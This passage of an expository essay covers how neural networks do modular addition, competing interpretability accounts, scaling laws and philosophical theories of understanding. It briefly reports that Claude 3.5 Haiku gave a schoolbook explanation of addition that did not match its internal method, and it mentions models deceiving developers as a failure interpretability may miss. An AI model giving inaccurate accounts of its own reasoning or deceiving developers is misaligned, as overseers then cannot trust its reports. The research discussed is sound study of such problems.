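The network was a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer has an *attention* mechanism, which moves information between positions in the input, and layers of ordinary units. This one had more than 200,000 weights and a single layer of 512 units. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and kept the rest for testing. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others. It got nearly all of the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

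Nobody had told the network how to add. When Nanda and colleagues examined its weights, they found that it placed the numbers around circles and added them as angles. Each circle has a frequency k, the number of times one goes round it while counting from 0 to 113. The network gives every possible answer c a score, which is roughly

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where a and b are the inputs and the sum runs over a few frequencies. (The real network also multiplies each cosine by a constant.) It then outputs the answer with the highest score. A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so every term reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer.

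The same method gives 7 + 8 modulo 12 on an ordinary clock face. Each hour is 30°, so 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. The angles add up to 450°, which is one full turn plus 90°, and 90° is 3 o'clock.

The network stores each angle as a pair of coordinates, its cosine and its sine, so it needs the school formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum. The coordinates of 7 are (−0.866, −0.5) and those of 8 are (−0.5, −0.866). The formulas give

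cos(210° + 240°) = (−0.866)(−0.5) − (−0.5)(−0.866) = 0

sin(210° + 240°) = (−0.5)(−0.5) + (−0.866)(−0.866) = 1

and the point (0, 1) is at 90°.

With one circle, the right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours on the circle. Adding a second circle widens the gap. The table shows some of the scores for 7 + 8 modulo 12 with frequencies 1 and 5.

| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 | Total |
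|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 9 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

With frequency 1 alone, 3 scores only 0.13 higher than the next-best answers, but with both frequencies the gap grows to 1. The gap is even smaller modulo 113, where some wrong answer scores more than 0.998 on any single frequency. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

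They tested this account in several ways. The network produces about 1.4 million scores, one for each of the 113 possible answers to each of the 12,769 pairs. A sum of cosines at the five frequencies explained 95% of the variation in these scores. Of the 512 units, 433 closely followed a formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. When they replaced the outputs of those 433 units with the formulas' values, the network's accuracy did not change, and its loss rose by only 3%.

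When they removed any one of the five frequencies from the scores, the loss got much worse, but when they removed everything else, it fell by 70%. This is strong evidence that the frequencies are part of the real mechanism, because a pattern that merely accompanied it would be unlikely to work better alone than the whole network did.

The account also explained the delayed jump in test accuracy. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs. Over the next 8,000, it gradually came to rely on the circles, but the loss on the test pairs hardly moved, so somebody watching only the test results would have missed most of what it was learning. Weight decay, a part of the training rule that steadily shrinks the weights, finally removed the memorised answers and let the test accuracy rise sharply.

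Nanda and colleagues could not predict when such a jump would happen. They also warned that their analysis took a lot of manual work on one tiny network, and that larger models use more and bigger *circuits*, which are groups of components that carry out a task together.

### The clock and the pizza

Later researchers agreed that such networks use circles but disagreed about how. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition modulo 59. They called the method described above the "Clock" and reported that networks with a simplified attention mechanism use a different one, which they called the "Pizza".

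In the Pizza method, the network averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 7 and 8 lies in the direction of 225°. Doubling this angle gives 450°, or 90° after a full turn, so the answer is again 3. The midpoint between 1 and 2 lies on the opposite side of the centre, at 45°, and doubling that also gives 90°. All the midpoints for a given answer therefore lie on one line through the centre, and the network only has to identify the pair of opposite pizza slices that contains the line. The score for frequency k becomes

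|cos(πk(a − b)/59)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which is zero when the two inputs are directly opposite each other on the circle. On the clock face, the midpoint of 2 and 8 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 3 and 9, although the answers should be 10 and 0. A network that uses the Pizza method with one circle should fail on such pairs.

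Zhong and colleagues tested for this weakness by reducing the simplified network to one circle. Its overall accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every pair wrong at certain differences between a and b. With three circles, which have different blind spots, its accuracy was 91.4%. The accuracy of a network with ordinary attention did not depend on the difference in this way. After this reduction, the Pizza formula also explained about 99% of the variation in the simplified network's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

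Changing the width of the network or the strength of its attention could abruptly switch it from one method to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza method in parallel, and others used neither method. If small design changes can lead to different algorithms for a task as simple as adding hours on a clock, researchers may have to explain every large model from scratch.

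Zhong and colleagues also did not explain how the layer of units doubles the angle. They tested every possible input to show that it does. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out this gap and argues that the layer performs a kind of numerical integration, in which many units each contribute a small piece of an area.

Two papers with some of the same authors then argued that the networks have much more in common. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares all the methods to the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about identifying a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The first remainder fits 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second fits 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on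 both lists.

This exact method needs a modulus that can be factored, so it can't work for 59 or 113, which are prime. McCracken and colleagues argue that the networks use an approximate version. In this version, the units for each frequency give higher scores to a group of answers that lie close together on that frequency's circle, and only the right answer is in every frequency's group. The researchers prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, six random frequencies give at least a 90% chance that the right answer modulo 113 will outscore every wrong one by more than a tenth of the maximum score. Thirteen are enough for a modulus of a million. When they trained networks with different moduli, the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically.

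In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues go further and deny that the Clock arises naturally. They examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In the supposed Clock network, the values entering the layer of units formed the same flat disc as in the Pizza network, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. Its units also responded most strongly when the two inputs were close together on the circle, which Zhong and colleagues had considered a sign of the Pizza.

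Whether two networks use the same algorithm depends partly on how detailed the comparison is. McCracken and colleagues note that programmers can write breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a set of connected points, with different data structures and still call it the same algorithm. They also challenge part of the earlier explanation by Nanda and colleagues, who described the units with formulas that multiply the two inputs' sines and cosines. McCracken and colleagues found that a sum of one wave for each input fits the first layer better.

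So researchers have revised their account of how one of the best-understood networks in the field reaches its answers. They have kept the circles, the handful of frequencies and the formula for the scores, the parts that the removal experiments tested most directly. The steps between the circles and the scores were harder to establish, because different steps can lead to nearly the same scores.

### How language models do sums

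Language models learn arithmetic while learning to predict text, so they may not use the same methods as a network trained only to add. Researchers have published several explanations of how language models do arithmetic.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models, including two versions of Meta's Llama 3. They gave a model a problem such as 226 − 68 and replaced one component's output with that component's output for a different problem, such as 21 + 17. If the model became less likely to answer 158 and more likely to answer 38, the component mattered. They used this technique, called *activation patching*, to find a circuit in which a few attention components carry information about the numbers and the operation to the end of the problem, and the middle and later layers of units then build up the answer.

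To check the circuit, the researchers replaced everything outside it with average values. The circuit kept 96% of the model's performance, by a measure based on the correct answer's score. They used only problems the model already answered correctly, so this figure does not cover its mistakes.

About 200 units per layer accounted for most of the circuit's effect on the answer, and many of them followed a recognisable rule. One unit in Llama 3, for example, responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. No such unit can do the subtraction alone. But if a second unit raises the scores of numbers that end in 8, and a third raises the scores of numbers between 140 and 160, then 158 is the only number whose score all three raise. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", because it combines many partial rules instead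 of using a single procedure or a memorised table of sums.

The researchers matched 91% of the 3,200 most important units for each operation to at least one such rule. Their program counted a match when the problems that activated a unit overlapped by more than 60% with those the rule covered. The matches are therefore approximate, and many units probably do things that their rules leave out.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. If the helix makes one turn every ten numbers, a point's height shows roughly how large the number is, and its angle shows the last digit. The researchers proposed that the models add by combining two helices with the Clock method, and supported this explanation by altering the models' internal values and observing the effects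 on the answers.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the size of the answer, while another computes its last digit, 5, from 6 + 9 = 15. If the first path narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, only 95 fits both. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. It had presumably learned that explanation from human writing, separately from learning to add. A model's description of its own method is therefore poor evidence of the method it used.

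These explanations conflict less than their titles suggest. A unit that favours answers ending in 8 could be responding to an angle on a helix, and one that favours answers between 150 and 180 could be responding to a height. Nikankin and colleagues accepted earlier evidence that models represent numbers with waves, but thought the waves were only part of a more complex mechanism. Researchers still dispute whether the units work together as one procedure or whether thousands of separate rules happen to coincide on the right answer often enough.

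If the bag of heuristics is the better description of how language models do arithmetic, Hanson's phrase "a mass of details" fits it fairly well. None of the rules is hard to understand, but there are thousands for each operation, whereas people use one short procedure.

### Whether reverse engineering can scale up

Addition is an easy case because researchers know the right answer to every problem and can describe the inputs exactly. They have no such advantages when a model writes an essay or gives medical advice.

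Researchers also need a way to divide a large model into meaningful parts. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite the model's internal values as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. These features are often easier to label than the units. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that by mid-2024 researchers could extract features from models with billions of weights. It also lists problems with the method: some features never become active, some duplicate others, and some split into several narrower ones. Training the autoencoder again from a different random start can produce a different dictionary, so a dictionary may partly reflect the autoencoder that produced it.

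Experiments on networks can be misleading in other ways. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers may have strong evidence that a model stores a concept in one place, yet find that they can change the model's information about the concept by editing another. Models also contain separate groups of components that do exactly the same thing. When researchers switch off one component, others sometimes take over its function, so a component that the model normally uses could appear unimportant in an experiment.

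In a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers estimated that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even these successes, they said, captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They chose prompts they expected to be manageable, so the share for ordinary conversations could be lower.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was nevertheless optimistic. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he compared the goal to an MRI scan for AI and hoped that by 2027 interpretability would reliably detect most problems in models. He described the work as a race because models were improving so fast that people might have to rely on extremely powerful ones before they could examine them properly.

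A month later, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the field was pursuing the wrong goal. They compared networks to other complex systems, such as the weather and the brain, which people cannot usefully explain by tracing every small part. A model can take up a terabyte, and they doubted that anyone could explain it briefly enough for a person to grasp. They also pointed to years of promising methods that had produced little of practical use. Instead, they recommended studying patterns spread across many units, for example by finding the internal direction that corresponds to honesty and strengthening it.

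Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument from size is weaker than their argument from experience. Nanda and colleagues summarised the scores of a network with over 200,000 weights in one line, so a large file does not always need a large explanation. But that network had a single regular task, whereas a language model also has to store many facts. Hendrycks and Hiscott want researchers to begin at a higher level, as meteorologists study pressure systems without following each molecule of air, but they do not advise people to stop looking inside networks.

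Nanda moved some way in the same direction. In March 2025 his team at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders were worse than *linear probes* at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, and gave its work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. A linear probe is a much simpler method that takes a weighted sum of the model's internal values to judge whether a particular property is present. That December, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team announced a wider change, from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to working on specific safety problems where it could measure success.

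In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe six approaches that researchers now follow, including the pragmatic and ambitious ones. They consider whether understanding how models work makes them safer, and say it is not yet clear that current methods can deal with crucial failures that ordinary testing misses, such as a model deceiving its developers. They also warn that a partial or mistaken explanation can create false confidence. The arithmetic research shows how easily this could happen, since two groups can find plenty of evidence in the same trained network and still describe its method differently.

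The experiments show that some of what happens inside a network is intelligible. Researchers have found circles, helices and simple rules, and have changed a network's behaviour in the ways their explanations predicted. But they have explained only parts of large models, and nobody has reverse-engineered a whole one. Cammarata's labels for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, even if they hold up, will not amount to reverse-engineering the whole model.

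### A mechanics of learning

Other researchers hope to understand networks without following individual units. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a mathematical theory of training is emerging, which they propose to call *learning mechanics*. They say the main obstacle is complexity rather than opacity, since researchers can record every weight at every step of training. They think tracking each weight is nearly hopeless, so they look for laws about the network as a whole, like those physicists have for gases.

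They offer five kinds of evidence:

1. Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly. One example is a network without the function g, which still learns in an interesting way. Under certain starting conditions it picks up the strongest patterns in the data first and the weaker ones later, and ordinary networks often behave similarly.
2. Very large networks become simpler in certain limits. The infinitely wide networks that Roberts described cannot learn new features, but in another version of the limit the network's internal representations do adapt to the data.
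3. Some measurements of whole networks follow simple laws.
4. Researchers can separate the effects of the settings that they choose before training, such as the size of each step.
5. Different networks often end up alike. Image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, and the internal representations of language and vision models become more similar as the models improve. How similar they look depends on the measure, though.

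One of the simple laws concerns the step size, η. Near a minimum, the loss along one direction is approximately ½sx², where x is the distance from the minimum and s is the *sharpness*, or how strongly the loss curves. The slope is sx, so a step of gradient descent changes x to x − ηsx = (1 − ηs)x. If η is 0.1 and s is 15, each step multiplies x by −0.5, and the weight approaches the minimum. Raising s to 25 changes the multiplier to −1.5, so the weight overshoots the minimum by more each time. The weight converges only if s is below 2/η, which is 20 here.

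In experiments that used the whole dataset at each step, the sharpness of several types of network rose to about 2/η and then hovered there, without the weights diverging. Part of the reason it stops rising is that the swings push the weights towards flatter regions, which reduces the sharpness again. Researchers still can't fully explain why the sharpness rises in the first place.

### Scaling laws

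The most influential laws predict how much a model improves as its developers make it bigger. For a language model, the loss is usually the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that, when neither data nor training time was the bottleneck, the loss L of a language model with N weights was close to

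L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

The exponent determines how quickly the loss falls. Each tenfold increase in the number of weights multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.076), or about 0.84, which is a reduction of about 16%. The last column of the table converts the loss to a probability, e^(−L), which is the geometric mean (a kind of average) of the probabilities the model gave to the right continuations.

| Weights | Predicted loss | Typical probability of the right continuation |
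|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.38 | 9% |
| 10 billion | 1.99 | 14% |
| 100 billion | 1.67 | 19% |

Later researchers revised the numbers and showed that developers should increase data along with model size. But the basic pattern, a simple power law in size, data and computing power, has held up, and companies use it to decide how to spend their computing budgets.

Nobody knows exactly why scaling laws hold. Simon and colleagues mention several possible explanations, most of which trace the laws to patterns in the data, but no theory can reliably predict the exponent for a realistic model before training. In this respect, scaling laws resemble Kepler's laws, which accurately described planetary orbits decades before Newton explained them.

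Theory has done more to explain how to choose the step size, also called the learning rate. Developers used to find that the best learning rate for a small network was too high for a wider one. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a unit has 100 inputs of about 1 each, and a training step raises each of its weights by 0.001. The unit's total rises by about 0.1. With 10,000 inputs, the same change to each weight raises the total by about 10, which could easily wreck what the network has learned.

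The remedy is to write the learning rate as

η = η₀ × widthᶜ

and to work out which power c keeps the changes at a sensible size as the network gets wider. In this example c is −1. A network that is 100 times wider then takes steps 100 times smaller, and the total again rises by 0.1. The full method, known as μP, gives similar rules for the starting weights and the output layer. In experiments on transformers of different widths, the best η₀ stayed nearly the same under μP, whereas under the standard settings the best learning rate fell as the networks got wider. Developers can therefore tune a small, cheap model and use the result for a large one.

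This is better evidence for a theory of deep learning than a law that fits past measurements, because the mathematics led developers to do something new and it worked. But the derivation applies to infinitely wide networks, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that it does not fully explain why the method works so well at the widths people use.

### Objections to a general theory

Simon and colleagues respond to several arguments that such a theory is impossible or not worth having. One is that capable people have looked for decades and would have found it by now. They reply that deep learning has only recently become successful enough to supply good phenomena to study, that far more people now work on it, and that major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the failure so far proves the theory impossible, but it does not show that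 the search will succeed. Simon and colleagues admit that theory still plays little part in everyday deep learning practice.

Some researchers argue that people can use a theory of one part of a language model before they have a theory of the whole. This is their reply to the objection that language models are far too complicated to explain from first principles. For example, learning-rate transfer works on large language models, although nobody can derive a language model's behaviour from the mathematics of training.

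Other sceptics say that researchers need a theory of data instead, because a network's abilities come from patterns in its training data. Simon and colleagues think researchers need both. This concession matters a great deal for language models because their data is human writing, and a full theory of that data would have to explain what people write about and why.

They also consider the suggestion that AI will understand itself before humans do, making human theorists unnecessary. They expect people to keep working alongside AI systems on such problems for some time, and they add that people who want to oversee AI will need a theory humans can read, unless they are willing to let the systems police themselves. This second point is stronger because it holds even if AI systems turn out to be much better theorists.

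In the 2025 paper discussed earlier, Wilson argues that some of deep learning's most famous puzzles don't need a special theory. One is that a network flexible enough to memorise random labels can still do well on new examples when it learns from real labels. He shows that a polynomial with many powers of x can do the same if the higher powers are penalised more heavily. It can bend enough to fit pure noise, but if the data lie near a simple curve, the fitted curve will be simple too. Wilson calls this a soft preference for simplicity, since it allows complicated solutions but favours simple ones.

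His argument removes much of the mystery about why large networks generalise. Simon and colleagues accept the general idea, but say researchers still have to work out how a network's design and training produce the preference for simplicity, and what exactly counts as simple for a network.

### Averages and single answers

A scaling law describes average performance, and two models with the same average can behave very differently on a particular question. Suppose a test contains only two words to predict. One model gives the right words probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, and another gives both a probability of 0.1. Both pairs of probabilities multiply to 0.01, so both models have an average loss of 2.3. Yet the first model is fairly likely to get the first word right and very unlikely to get the second.

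The other laws of training have the same limitation. They can help a developer choose a learning rate or predict how much a larger model will improve, but they cannot explain why a model recommended one drug over another. Simon and colleagues accept this. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect the study of a model's goals and personality to resemble psychology. Just as a doctor needs biology as well as physics to diagnose a patient, explaining a particular model's output requires interpretability as well as the laws of training.

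Interpretability is the approach that could explain individual answers, but so far it does so only partly and only for some prompts. Interpretability and the theory of training may help each other. Interpretability researchers often assume that a network stores a concept as a single direction or does a task in one place, and a theory of training could show when those assumptions are safe. Interpretability has already given theorists specific findings to explain, such as the circles in the addition network, and several theorists have since worked out mathematically why training produces those circles.

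## What understanding requires

Guest and her colleagues hold that experts already understand neural networks, while many of the people who build them deny it. Part of their disagreement is about what understanding is. Philosophers have proposed several answers, which are easiest to compare when applied to a machine that engineers understand, such as a satellite navigation receiver.

### Two people with the same phone

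Nora and Tom both use their phones to find their way. Nora knows only that the position shown is nearly always right. Tom knows that each satellite broadcasts the time and its own location. He also knows that the phone compares the time in the signal with its own clock and multiplies the delay by the speed of light to get its distance from that satellite. Light travels about 300 metres in a microsecond (a millionth of a second), so Tom can infer that a one-microsecond error in a satellite's clock shifts the calculated distance by about 300 metres.

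Tom also knows how a phone with a cheap clock can find its position. A phone on a straight 10 km road with a transmitter at each end might measure 4.3 km to one transmitter and 6.3 km to the other. These distances add up to 10.6 km, which is 0.6 km too much. If the transmitters' clocks are right, the phone's clock must be a microsecond fast, which adds 0.3 km to each distance. The phone is therefore 4 km from one end and 6 km from the other. A real phone has to find three coordinates as well as its clock error, so it needs four satellites.

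He can say why engineers correct the satellites' clocks for relativity. Weaker gravity makes the clocks gain about 45 microseconds a day relative to clocks on the ground, and their speed makes them lose about 7. Without a correction, the measured distances would drift by about 11 km a day. He also knows that tall buildings cause errors because they reflect the signals, and a 60-metre detour makes a satellite seem 60 metres further away.

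Almost any philosopher would agree that Tom understands satellite navigation to some extent and Nora does not. They disagree about what makes the difference.

### A set of abilities

In *Understanding Why* (2016), Alison Hills argues that the difference lies in what a person can do. To understand why something happens, a person needs six abilities as well as the right belief about its cause. The table applies these abilities to an error in Tom's position on a street of tall buildings.

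| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Follow somebody else's explanation | An engineer blames reflections, and Tom sees how they would cause the error |
| Explain it in one's own words | Tom tells a friend that a reflected signal arrives late |
| Infer the effect from the cause | Told that signals are bouncing off the towers, he expects an error |
| Infer a similar effect from a similar cause | Told that a satellite's clock is wrong, he expects a wrong distance |
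| Give the cause when told the effect | Told of the error, he blames reflections |
| Give a similar cause for a similar effect | Told of an error below a cliff, he blames reflections from the rock |

Nora has none of these abilities. If an engineer told her that the error comes from reflections, she would know why it happens but would gain few of them. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, gives a similar example. Someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases are warming the Earth knows why it is warming, but may have no idea how a massive volcanic eruption would affect the temperature.

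The abilities are a good test of understanding, but they may be only its symptoms. Newman (2012), in *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding*, complained that earlier accounts explained how to recognise understanding but not what it is. A person who had memorised a long list of faults and their causes could pass much of Hills's test. Hills can reasonably reply that the person would fail on any fault missing from the list, but this doesn't explain what Tom has in his head that lets him deal with new cases.

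### A correct explanation

In *No Understanding without Explanation* (2013), Michael Strevens argues that a person understands a phenomenon only by grasping a correct scientific explanation of it. On his view, Tom has such an explanation. Kareem Khalifa argues in a 2017 book that understanding comes in degrees. People understand better as they grasp more of the correct explanations and the connections between them, and as their grasp comes closer to scientific knowledge. By this standard, Tom understands the errors fairly well, and an engineer who has tested reflections against other possible causes understands them better. Nora has a record of success but no explanation.

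On this view, somebody who confidently blames the errors on office wifi does not understand them, however satisfying the story seems. But people also seem to understand some things without being able to state an explanation. Páez takes an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton. A person who watches an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, can come to see why planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky, without being able to put the reason into words.

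Strevens could answer that the person has grasped an explanation in a form other than words. This is plausible, but it stretches the term "explanation". Páez warns that the term loses its definite meaning if people apply it to anything that makes an AI system easier to understand.

### Seeing consequences without calculating

In a 2005 article, Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks argue that scientists understand a phenomenon through a theory that is intelligible to them and meets the usual standards of logic and evidence. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, anyone who thinks of a gas as flying molecules can see that heating it in a closed container makes the molecules hit the walls harder, so the pressure rises.

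Tom can likewise see that a late signal makes a satellite seem too far away, while Nora has no theory to draw consequences from. The criterion also separates Tom from people who know more physics but can only put numbers into formulas, like the students who can solve every exam question in quantum mechanics but cannot make sense of the theory.

A harder question for Tom is what would happen to people's positions without the relativity correction. If every satellite clock gained the same amount, the phone would treat the gain as an error in its own clock, as on the straight road, and most of it would drop out of the position. The remaining error would come mainly from differences between the satellites, whose orbits are not perfectly circular. Many popular accounts claim instead that positions would drift by 11 km a day. If Tom can see why most of the gain drops out, without working through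 the equations, he understands the system better than somebody who only remembers that figure.

Thompson observes in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* that someone may fully understand an incorrect theory and be able to use it. This possibility is the main difficulty for de Regt and Dieks. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, and that air can hold only so much of it. They could see at once why a candle goes out under a jar, and for a time their theory met the day's standards of evidence. Either they understood burning, or understanding a phenomenon takes more than an intelligible theory supported by the evidence available at the time.

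### Compression

In *Understanding as Compression* (2019), Daniel Wilkenfeld argues, roughly, that one person understands a thing better than another if the first can produce more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation. Tom works out most of his answers from one principle, that distance is delay times the speed of light, while Nora would have to learn every fact about clocks, cliffs and tunnels separately.

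This standard differs from Kolmogorov complexity in counting only descriptions that a person can use, so AlphaZero's training program does not count as a description of AlphaZero. Thompson reports a similar view from the neuroscientists Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording, who hold that any meaningful understanding of a neural network must be short enough for a person to take in, as a textbook is.

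But a short representation can be useful to someone who does not see why it works. Suppose Lena has memorised a formula that converts clock errors into distance errors, without knowing that it has to do with signals. Her formula is as short as Tom's principle and gives the same numbers. Wilkenfeld can point out that Tom gets more out of his principle because it also covers reflections. But Lena could learn a formula for reflections too and still not know what the two formulas have in common.

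Some subjects may also have no short, accurate description. Thompson quotes another author who compares a fixed preference for simplicity to a broken thermometer that always reads zero. Such a preference stays the same whether or not the truth is simple.

### Useful falsehoods

Tom's principle isn't quite true. According to it, signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, but the atmosphere delays them, often by enough to add several metres to a calculated distance. Tom still understands the phone better than Nora, who believes only that it is reliable and may have no false beliefs about it.

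Catherine Elgin's account deals well with this. She holds that understanding is a grasp of a whole body of information that is grounded in fact, responds to evidence, and allows a person to reason and perhaps act. Parts of it may be false if they are "true enough", meaning their errors do not matter for the purpose at hand. Tom's principle is true enough for driving to a restaurant but not for marking the boundary of a building site. Nora's single belief is true, but she can infer very little from it.

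Páez uses Elgin's idea against philosophers who think people can understand why something happened only through a true explanation. An engineer might use Newton's physics to work out why a bridge collapsed. Strictly speaking, Newton's theory is false, but it would be absurd to conclude that the engineer cannot understand the collapse.

A critic can reply that only the truths contribute to understanding. Tom understands because distance is *approximately* delay times the speed of light, and he could switch to the approximate statement without losing anything. This seems right for Tom, but it is less clear for an economist whose model contains perfectly rational shoppers, because nobody may know how to replace the model with an equally useful list of approximate truths. Some philosophers take the middle position that only the central beliefs must be true.

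### How much detail is enough

How much detail a person needs to understand a machine depends on the question they are asking. A detail matters if changing it would change the answer. Nobody understands a satellite navigation system down to every transistor. If that were the standard, nobody would understand any modern machine, and it would be no criticism of neural networks to say that people don't understand them.

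| Person | Question | Needs to understand | Can ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Why is my position wrong on this street? | Reflections from buildings | Delays in the atmosphere |
| Surveyor | Why are my measurements worse on some afternoons? | Delays in the atmosphere | How the chip does arithmetic |
| Chip designer | Why does the receiver drain the battery? | How the chip does arithmetic | Why satellite clocks gain time |

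Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, gives an example from programming. A computer can find the factorial of 7 (7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) by keeping a running product, or by defining it as 7 times the factorial of 6, the factorial of 6 as 6 times the factorial of 5, and so on down to 1. A climate scientist whose model needs factorials can ignore which method the computer uses, because both give the same number, but a programmer who needs to inspect the calculation halfway through has to know.

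Understanding also comes in degrees. Crook and Kästner suggest in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman* that people understand a phenomenon to the extent that they can make rough predictions about it without exact calculation, answer many kinds of questions about it in detail, and control it or at least describe how one could. Tom does quite well on the first two. As for control, he couldn't repair a satellite, but he knows that walking away from the towers will help.

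Much of what people understand about navigation is spread among specialists in atomic clocks, orbits, radio and chip design. Thompson notes that we can speak of a whole scientific field as understanding something. This works because nearly every part of the system has someone who can answer what-if questions about it, and the specialists know enough about each other's work to combine their answers.

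Developers cannot fully understand a large neural network by pooling what they know. One may know the architecture, another the training data and a third the chips, but none of them knows the algorithm that the trained network carries out. It is therefore misleading to excuse the opacity of networks because no single person understands a car or a phone either.

### Understanding a model and understanding the world with it

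Scientists often care less about a model than about the thing it models. In 2021 the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argued that neuroscience faces a trade-off between how accurately a model predicts and how much understanding it can give. She compared two methods of predicting arm movement from brain activity. In the first, from the 1980s, each neuron has a preferred direction. Researchers draw an arrow in that direction for every neuron, longer if the neuron is more active, and add up the arrows to estimate where the arm will go. The second, a neural network from 2012, predicts the movement more accurately, but its calculation is much harder to follow.

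Crook and Kästner accept that the network is harder to understand. They reply that neuroscientists want to understand the brain, and that how easily people understand a model is a poor guide to how much they can learn from it. Researchers can analyse a trained network afterwards and combine the results with other experiments. Chirimuuta had anticipated part of this reply by arguing that even if researchers could write down the network's equations, these would have too many terms to be intelligible. Crook and Kästner answer that a complicated model can still teach people something if interpreting it is feasible. Their answer therefore depends largely on whether researchers can interpret such models, which they have so far done only for parts of large networks.

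Mathematicians have gained understanding from a network without fully understanding the network itself. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) describes a group studying knots who suspected a connection between a knot's geometry and a number called its signature, which comes from algebra. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for chance, so there probably was a connection. By checking which measurements affected the predictions most, they narrowed the search to three measurements. They then formed a conjecture, revised it and proved a theorem. Others can check the proof without trusting the network. Duede concludes that opacity matters much more when people use a network's output to justify a claim than when they use it to decide what to investigate.

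### Sullivan's uncertain link

Sullivan argues that even without such a proof, opacity is often not the main obstacle. When a model fails to help people understand the world, she thinks the cause is usually *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model with its subject.

Sullivan's first example is a model by the economist Thomas Schelling that anyone can run with two kinds of coins on a checkerboard. A coin stays where it is if at least 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind, and otherwise moves to the nearest empty square. A coin with eight neighbours needs only three like itself, so it can stay where it is while in the minority, yet the board usually ends up segregated. The model is completely transparent, but in 1971 it showed only how neighbourhoods *could* become segregated. Sullivan holds that it did not help explain real segregation until about twenty years later,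 when surveys gave limited evidence that people's preferences about neighbours were among the causes.

She then compares three neural networks that she considers about equally opaque.

- One identifies melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs. Doctors already have extensive evidence that the appearance of a mole is related to cancer, so the link is strong. Sullivan thinks the network can help doctors and patients understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy, although the developers trained it mainly on white skin and it is unreliable for other skin tones.
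- Deep Patient predicts diseases from medical records. Its developers trained it on about 700,000 patients and tested it on 76,214 others or a subset of them for 78 conditions, including schizophrenia. It was more accurate than earlier methods but surprisingly poor at predicting uncomplicated diabetes. The developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test says little about a patient. The network may therefore have been relying partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, and the link to the causes of disease is uncertain.
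- A third network guesses from dating-site photographs whether a person is gay. Given five photographs of each of two people, one gay and one straight, it picked correctly 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But the network also used grooming and styles of photograph, which have nothing to do with hormones before birth. Sullivan considers this link extremely weak.

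If people can learn different amounts from equally opaque networks, opacity cannot explain the difference. Sullivan concludes that people can understand a phenomenon through an opaque model as long as they know in general terms how the model works and have good evidence linking it to the phenomenon.

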